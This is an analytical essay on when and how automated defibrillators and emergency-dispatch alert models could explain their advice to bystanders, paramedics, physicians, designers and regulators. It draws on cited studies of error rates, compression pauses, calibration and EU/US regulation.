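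Other kinds of display can also persuade people to use a system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team that had expected to need SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), LIME or Grad-CAM to win clinicians' trust. But the clinicians didn't ask for detailed explanations. A graph of the model's predictions for successive five-second windows was enough for them to consider the model's output, even when they disagreed with it. The study doesn't establish that their trust was warranted, but the graph shows the model's actual output, so it can't be unfaithful in the way a saliency map can.

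An unfaithful explanation is particularly harmful to accountability, because the family would receive a false account of why the device acted. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises the argument of Babic and colleagues, who call the result of such after-the-fact explanations "ersatz understanding", in which people feel that they understand the model better when they don't. Doctors also rationalise their decisions afterwards, but a network has the advantage that an investigator can repeat its calculation exactly.

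After a disputed shock, the investigator would need the signal the algorithm processed, the software version, the network's output and the cut-off. With these, they could alter the strip and check what the advice depended on. If halving the height of the T waves changed the advice to "no shock", they could tell the family that the device had probably mistaken those waves for heartbeats. The manufacturer could then test how often this happens in other patients with tall T waves, and fix the algorithm if the error is common.

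## What a rescuer could use, and when

A bystander has to act on the device's advice within seconds, while an investigator can spend weeks on one disputed ECG strip. How useful an explanation is therefore depends on how much time its reader has and which decision it could still change. The times in this table are rough.

| Person | Time | Decision an explanation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained bystander | a few seconds | whether to obey the prompt |
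| Paramedic who can switch to manual mode | 5 to 10 seconds | whether to override the advice |
| Physician reviewing the stored record | hours or days | the diagnosis and later treatment |
| Designer looking for faults | months | how the algorithm works |
| Regulator | months | whether the company may sell the device |

A bystander can't check a reason such as "irregular waves without QRS complexes", so hearing it could only make them more or less willing to follow the device's advice. A reason about the recording, such as "a pad is loose" or "someone is touching the patient", is useful because they can fix the problem.

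Extra information doesn't necessarily help. *Inverse Association Between Bystander Use of Audiovisual Feedback* (Obling, Hassager and colleagues, 2022) found that patients were less likely to regain their own circulation when bystanders used an AED's feedback on their CPR. Bystanders may use the feedback more in difficult arrests, so this doesn't show that the feedback did harm.

### Pauses, errors and ignored advice

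In *Perishock pause*, Cheskes, Schmicker and colleagues (2011) studied 815 people who had a cardiac arrest with a shockable rhythm outside hospital. When compressions stopped for at least 20 seconds before the shock, the odds of surviving to leave hospital were about half those with a pause under 10 seconds (odds ratio 0.47). Survival was 18% lower for each additional 5 seconds of pause. If the delay caused all of that fall, 5 more seconds would reduce a survival rate of 30% to about 25%. But crews may pause longer with patients who are harder to treat, so the delay may explain only part of the difference.

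Very short pauses may be less harmful. *Development of the probability of return of spontaneous circulation* (2009) used the ECG to estimate each patient's chance of regaining circulation. The chance fell steadily without compressions, but did not drop sharply in the first 5 seconds. The researchers concluded that pausing for a couple of seconds to analyse a clean trace may be acceptable.

The total pause in compressions before and after a shock also depends on the AED's design. In the simulation study *Quality of basic life support*, it varied almost fourfold between models, partly because some don't allow compressions while they charge.

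In *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) examined 1,114 AED recordings from real arrests to see how often things go wrong.

| Event | Number | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shock advice | 44 of 1,091 | device 15, operator 28, unknown 1 |
| Wrong no-shock advice | 26 of 2,219 | device 20, operator 6 |
| Shock advised but not delivered | 59 of 1,091 | operator didn't deliver it 33, someone removed the AED 17, operator switched it off 8, other 1 |

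Users failed to deliver an advised shock more often than the device wrongly advised one. The 33 operators who did not press the button may have been confused, frightened or busy with something else, so a reason might not have persuaded them. A fully automatic device would deliver the shock in many of these cases without explaining anything.

These figures suggest that roughly 960 of every 1,000 shock verdicts would be right and 40 wrong. If rescuers stopped for 5 seconds to read an explanation each time, they would delay about 960 useful shocks and avoid at most 40 unnecessary ones. Only 2 of the 44 wrong verdicts in the study led to a shock that changed the rhythm, so about 2 of the 40 would have done so. An unnecessary shock also interrupts compressions, but even a perfect explanation would probably do more harm than good if rescuers had to wait for it. A paramedic could still glance at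 one while the device charges.

A paramedic who distrusts the advice can read the trace instead, but this is not clearly safer. Betzer and Lyngby (2016), in *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress*, showed 20 cardiac arrest rhythms to 14 ambulance staff in an online questionnaire. The staff took 6.4 seconds per rhythm and were right 93% of the time. An AED took 6.7 seconds and made no mistakes. The study was very small, and the staff were presumably sitting at a screen rather than treating a patient, so the 93% may be optimistic. Reading the trace already takes up most of a paramedic's time, which leaves very little for looking at a coloured map as well.

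### Alerts to emergency dispatchers

The randomised trial of emergency-call alerts that Okada describes took place in Copenhagen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used a model that analysed emergency calls and estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the model detected a possible arrest, a computer randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see an alert.

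The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before that on average.

The trial is weak evidence that alerts can't help. Its sample size was based on an expected difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have produced a smaller difference. The trial is better evidence that dispatchers didn't always follow the alerts, since they missed 22 arrests that the model had flagged on their screens.

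Dispatchers had reason to ignore the alerts, because 82% were false. If they had followed every alert during the study, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent about 1,500 more ambulances on emergency responses, or roughly 28 for each additional arrest. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied whether the lack of explanations contributed to the dispatchers' reluctance. The false alerts, poor training and poor communication could also explain it.

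An explanation could probably have helped only if the dispatcher could check it immediately. For example, the screen could have quoted the caller's words, "he's making a snoring noise", and the dispatcher could then have asked whether the patient was breathing normally. The dispatcher could not have used a list of the model's internal weights in the same 20 seconds.

A defibrillator's shock advice is usually right, unlike this model's alerts. In the recordings that Zijlstra and colleagues examined, 96% of recommendations to shock were correct, compared with 18% of the Copenhagen alerts. Rescuers therefore have much less reason to hesitate, and there are fewer errors that an explanation could help them catch.

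### Naming the rhythm

A device could also give more specific advice instead of explaining "no shock". The network system of Jekova and colleagues names one of three rhythms, each of which calls for a different action:

- VF: deliver a shock.
- Organised rhythm: check for a pulse.
- Asystole: continue compressions.

A rescuer can act on these names without knowing how the system chose them. The researchers tested the system on recordings from the Paris Fire Brigade, with 393 episodes of VF, 2,025 of organised rhythm and 3,979 of asystole. Every second, the system analysed the latest 10 seconds of trace, so some windows in the "after compressions" results still contained artefact from compressions.

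| Actual rhythm | Named correctly during compressions | Named correctly after compressions | Main error during compressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VF | 93.1% | 98.1% | asystole (6.2%) |
| Organised rhythm | 72.1% | 87.5% | asystole (24.5%) |
| Asystole | 82.1% | 91.1% | organised rhythm (10.8%) |

The rescuer knows the name on the screen but not the actual rhythm. Multiplying these rates by the number of episodes shows how often each name would be right.

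| Name on the screen | Right during compressions | Right after compressions |
|---|---|---|
| VF | 51% | 88% |
| Organised rhythm | 77% | 85% |
| Asystole | 86% | 94% |

A "VF" label during compressions would be wrong about half the time. The system detects nearly all VF, but it also labels 7.1% of asystole as VF, and asystole is ten times as common in this test set. If a device displayed "VF" at this stage, rescuers could mistake a weak suspicion for a diagnosis.

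Confusing the two non-shockable rhythms, asystole and an organised rhythm, can lead a rescuer to take the wrong action, though it doesn't cause a wrong shock. If the device classifies an organised rhythm as asystole, the rescuer may continue compressions on someone who has regained a pulse. The reverse error leads to an unnecessary pulse check, which interrupts compressions. Agonal rhythms are especially difficult to classify, and during compressions the system classified 147 of 218 of them as asystole.

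The name also isn't necessarily the reason for the shock advice, because the system consists of two networks. The first estimates the probability of a shockable rhythm, pₛ. The second was trained only on non-shockable strips and estimates the probability pₒ that the rhythm is organised rather than asystole. The system combines them as follows:

- probability of VF = pₛ
- probability of organised rhythm = pₒ(1 − pₛ)
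- probability of asystole = (1 − pₒ)(1 − pₛ)

If pₛ is 0.2 and pₒ is 0.7, the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.24, and the system names an organised rhythm. This name is a second prediction about the patient. The first network made the decision to advise no shock, and it could have responded to something other than the separate beats that a rescuer might assume were the reason. The name can therefore be useful without faithfully explaining that decision.

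Knowing whether the patient has a pulse would matter more to the rescuer than knowing the shape of the beats. Eftestøl and colleagues divided organised rhythms into those with a pulse and those without, and also included VT, which the three-name system leaves out. Their low accuracy during compressions suggests that a defibrillator could give such detailed names only when the trace is clean.

### "Clean trace needed"

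Two commercial algorithms analyse the ECG during compressions and sometimes ask the rescuer to stop so that they can read a clean trace. Lee and colleagues report that one algorithm needed no pause in 72.3% of cases and the other in 70.4%. The two algorithms pause for different reasons, although these rates are similar.

The first, Analyze Whilst Compressing (AWC), is the algorithm in the French AED that Didon and colleagues studied. It never advises a shock based only on the ECG recorded during compressions. When it detects a possible shockable rhythm, it prompts the rescuer to pause, then checks for 5 seconds before advising a shock. If it detects a non-shockable rhythm, compressions continue until the regular check at two minutes. The 72.3% are therefore cases in which it found no sign of VF.

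The second, cprINSIGHT, outputs "shockable", "non-shockable" or "pause needed". *Analyzing the heart rhythm during chest compressions* (de Graaf, Beesems and colleagues, 2021) compared 425 arrests treated with this algorithm and 465 treated with a conventional AED. The median pause before a shock was 8 seconds with the algorithm and 22 seconds without it.

A message that explains the pause should reflect this difference. With AWC, an accurate message would be "possible shockable rhythm, stop compressions to confirm", and the crew could prepare for a shock. With cprINSIGHT, it would be "rhythm unclear, stop compressions". Didon and colleagues calculated from the original study that 152 of its 215 pauses were for asystole, so a crew that prepared for a shock at every pause would usually be wrong.

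"Clean trace needed" is a better explanation than most of those in the previous sections because the rescuer learns what is wrong with the evidence and how to improve it. It is also faithful if the algorithm has a "pause needed" output, and an investigator can later check whether the clean trace was enough to decide whether to shock.

However, these requests can cause pauses in patients who have no shockable rhythm. In the French study, this happened at least once in 76 of 271 patients (28%), and the pauses lasted a median of 10 seconds. The second check correctly rejected a shock for all 72 cases of asystole and for 42 of the 45 organised rhythms that the first stage had wrongly flagged.

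In one patient's recording, VF returned about 30 seconds after a shock, while rescuers were giving compressions. The AWC algorithm analysed the trace from 48 to 64 seconds, confirmed the rhythm at 70 seconds and allowed a second shock at 75 seconds. A conventional AED would not have analysed the rhythm until two minutes had passed. *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* estimates that continuous analysis could shorten the time in VF from 72 seconds per cycle to between 7 and 17 seconds.

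It is less clear whether this saves lives. *Rhythm Analysis during Compressions*, a draft review by Lukas, Bray and colleagues for an international resuscitation committee, describes a comparison of 285 patients treated with AWC and 285 treated earlier without it. Survival to hospital discharge did not differ significantly overall, but it was higher with AWC in a subgroup of patients who arrested in public places and were reached quickly with an AED. The reviewers found the evidence too weak for a treatment recommendation and called for trials.

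A manufacturer can make an algorithm look more accurate by having it request more pauses, because the difficult strips are then left out of the accuracy figures. Reports of sensitivity and specificity should therefore include how often the algorithm requests a pause. *Analyzing cardiac rhythm in the presence of chest compression artifact* describes an earlier algorithm that needed a pause in only 14% of cases, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 99%. It was tested on different recordings from the two marketed algorithms, so its better figures may not mean that it performs better.

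Some requests to pause compressions may be avoidable. Rescuers who give breaths stop after every 30 compressions, and *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports a median pause of 7 seconds. Krasteva and colleagues found that their 2023 network met the AHA's accuracy goals once its 10-second window contained 2 to 3 seconds without compressions. A device could therefore wait for the next breaths and request a pause only if the rescuer was giving compressions without breaths, or if the rhythm was still unclear afterwards.

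### Signal quality and probabilities

The number of seconds without compressions is also a simple measure of signal quality, and researchers have tested it on real arrests. The 2023 network's sensitivity for VF rose from 92–94% during compressions to 98–99% on the clean trace. A paramedic's screen could show "1 second of clean trace" beside the advice, which would be a better guide to its reliability than colours on the waves.

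Other quality checks can misclassify a shockable rhythm as noise. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children, reports that the algorithm missed some shockable strips. It lists VF with a rate above 500 per minute as a possible reason, because VF that fast resembles electrical noise from muscles. In such a case, a warning to keep the patient still would delay a shock the child needs.

The 2023 network's output lies between 0 and 1, but showing it to a rescuer as the chance of VF would be misleading, because the researchers made errors on VF count more heavily in training than errors on other rhythms. They used weights of 0.943 for VF and 0.057 for the other rhythms because only 5.7% of the training episodes were VF.

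Suppose that a fraction q of the strips with a certain appearance are VF, and that the network gives all of them the output p. The average training penalty is:

- −0.943 × q × ln(p) − 0.057 × (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the output with the smallest penalty:

- p / (1 − p) = 16.5 × q / (1 − q)

The factor 16.5 is 0.943 divided by 0.057. A network that learned perfectly would therefore give these outputs:

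| Output | Actual chance of VF |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 86% |

The weighting is sensible for choosing between shock and no shock, because missing VF is a serious error. But a "90%" on the screen would badly mislead a paramedic. An engineer could correct the output by dividing its odds by 16.5, then check the calibration on new cardiac arrests. The check is necessary because a real network won't learn perfectly and the proportion of VF varies between ambulance services.

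Jekova and colleagues report how often each rhythm name was correct overall, but not how often it was correct at a given probability. Their system also rescales both networks' outputs to put each cut-off at 0.5, which makes the probabilities even harder to interpret. For example, if pₛ is 0.45 and pₒ is 0.5, VF has the highest of the three probabilities (0.45 against 0.275 for each of the others), but the system still names an organised rhythm because VF needs at least 0.5. Here, "rhythm unclear" would be a more accurate output than any of the three names.

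High confidence scores made clinicians rely too much on an AI system for breast cancer, so even a calibrated score may be the wrong format for a rescuer. During a rescue, the defibrillator would be more useful if it responded to low confidence with an action, such as a prompt to get a clean trace, and saved the score for the record.

### What the law asks for

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Even a good explanation wouldn't qualify a shock advice algorithm for this exemption, because it excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from a device such as an ECG recorder. Many AED users aren't health professionals either. The FDA's guidance on the exemption,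 which it revised in January 2026, also treats urgent decisions as a problem, because a professional may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

Since 2015, the FDA has required AEDs to go through premarket approval, its most demanding route to market. The manufacturer has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, but there is no general requirement for the device to explain its advice each time. In practice, this is close to the view that trust should rest on validation.

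The EU's 2017 medical device regulation names AEDs as class III devices, the highest-risk class. An independent body must assess each device before it goes on sale. AEDs with certificates under the older directive can stay on the market until 31 December 2027 if they meet certain conditions. For devices that lay people use, the regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk that users will misinterpret the results. A confusing explanation on an AED's screen could therefore count against the device.

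The EU's AI Act treats an AED with a trained network as a high-risk system and adds duties for it. The device must keep automatic logs, come with information that lets users interpret the output, and allow suitable human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as 2 August 2028, so a manufacturer should check the date in the latest consolidated text.

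The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, but only for systems on a separate list of uses. That list includes software that classifies emergency calls, so the right could cover a tool like the one in Copenhagen. Defibrillators aren't on the list. They are high-risk because they are medical devices, so a patient who received a shock couldn't use this right to demand a reason.

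### One strip, during the rescue and afterwards

The case of the 47-year-old man whose AED mistook atrial waves for fine VF is a good test of what to show a rescuer and when. Hulleman and colleagues report that the AED analysed his heart rhythm twice. The first trace showed atrial fibrillation with slow ventricular beats, which the device correctly classified as non-shockable. Two minutes later the ventricular beats had stopped, and the remaining atrial waves were larger than the device's 0.08-millivolt limit for asystole.

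The table shows what information each person should get if the waves in the second strip have a typical amplitude of 0.12 millivolts and the device has a screen for trained users.

| When | Who | What the device should provide |
|---|---|---|
| During the rescue | Bystander | one instruction, with no reason |
| During the rescue | Paramedic | the live trace, with "Possible fine VF, 0.12 mV. Slow beats 2 minutes ago." |
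| Afterwards | Physician | both strips, the amplitude, the limit and the advice |
| Afterwards | Designer | the same data, the software version and the results of altered strips |

A bystander couldn't use the amplitude, and discussing fine VF would only delay the next compressions. The paramedic's line takes about two seconds to read. It shows that the waves are very small and that the patient recently had ventricular beats, which together suggest that the waves could come from the atria. The paramedic can then look at the trace and decide whether to override the advice. The line shouldn't include a saliency map, because it would probably colour all the waves, whether they came from the atria or the ventricles.

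The physician needs the record because hospitals don't routinely retrieve AED traces. According to Hulleman and colleagues, doctors generally take an AED shock as a sign that the patient had VF, which can lead to the wrong treatment. In this case, a cardiologist could correct the diagnosis by comparing the two strips, without any explanation of the algorithm.

For this device, the designer can run the strip again with a higher limit. A neural network might have no such limit to change. In that case, the designer could copy one of the man's own ventricular beats from the first strip into the second, which is better than inventing a beat, and run the network on the result.

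Suppose the shock probability fell from 0.81 to 0.12. The record could then include the sentence "Adding one ventricular beat from the earlier strip changed the advice to no shock." That would be a faithful statement about this strip, and the designer could repeat the test at several positions to check whether the result depended on where the beat was placed. The test wouldn't show that the waves were atrial, because adding a beat to real VF might change the advice too. The cardiologist would still have to diagnose that from the two strips.

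The designer would then look for the same error in other stored recordings. For example, in the study of children's arrests, all three wrong shock verdicts came from strips with very tall T waves, which the algorithm had counted as extra beats. If small atrial waves caused a similar group of errors, the manufacturer could raise the amplitude limit or make the device take the previous strip into account. But a higher limit would make the device miss some patients with real fine VF, so the manufacturer would have to test the change on strips with small atrial waves and strips with fine VF before releasing it.
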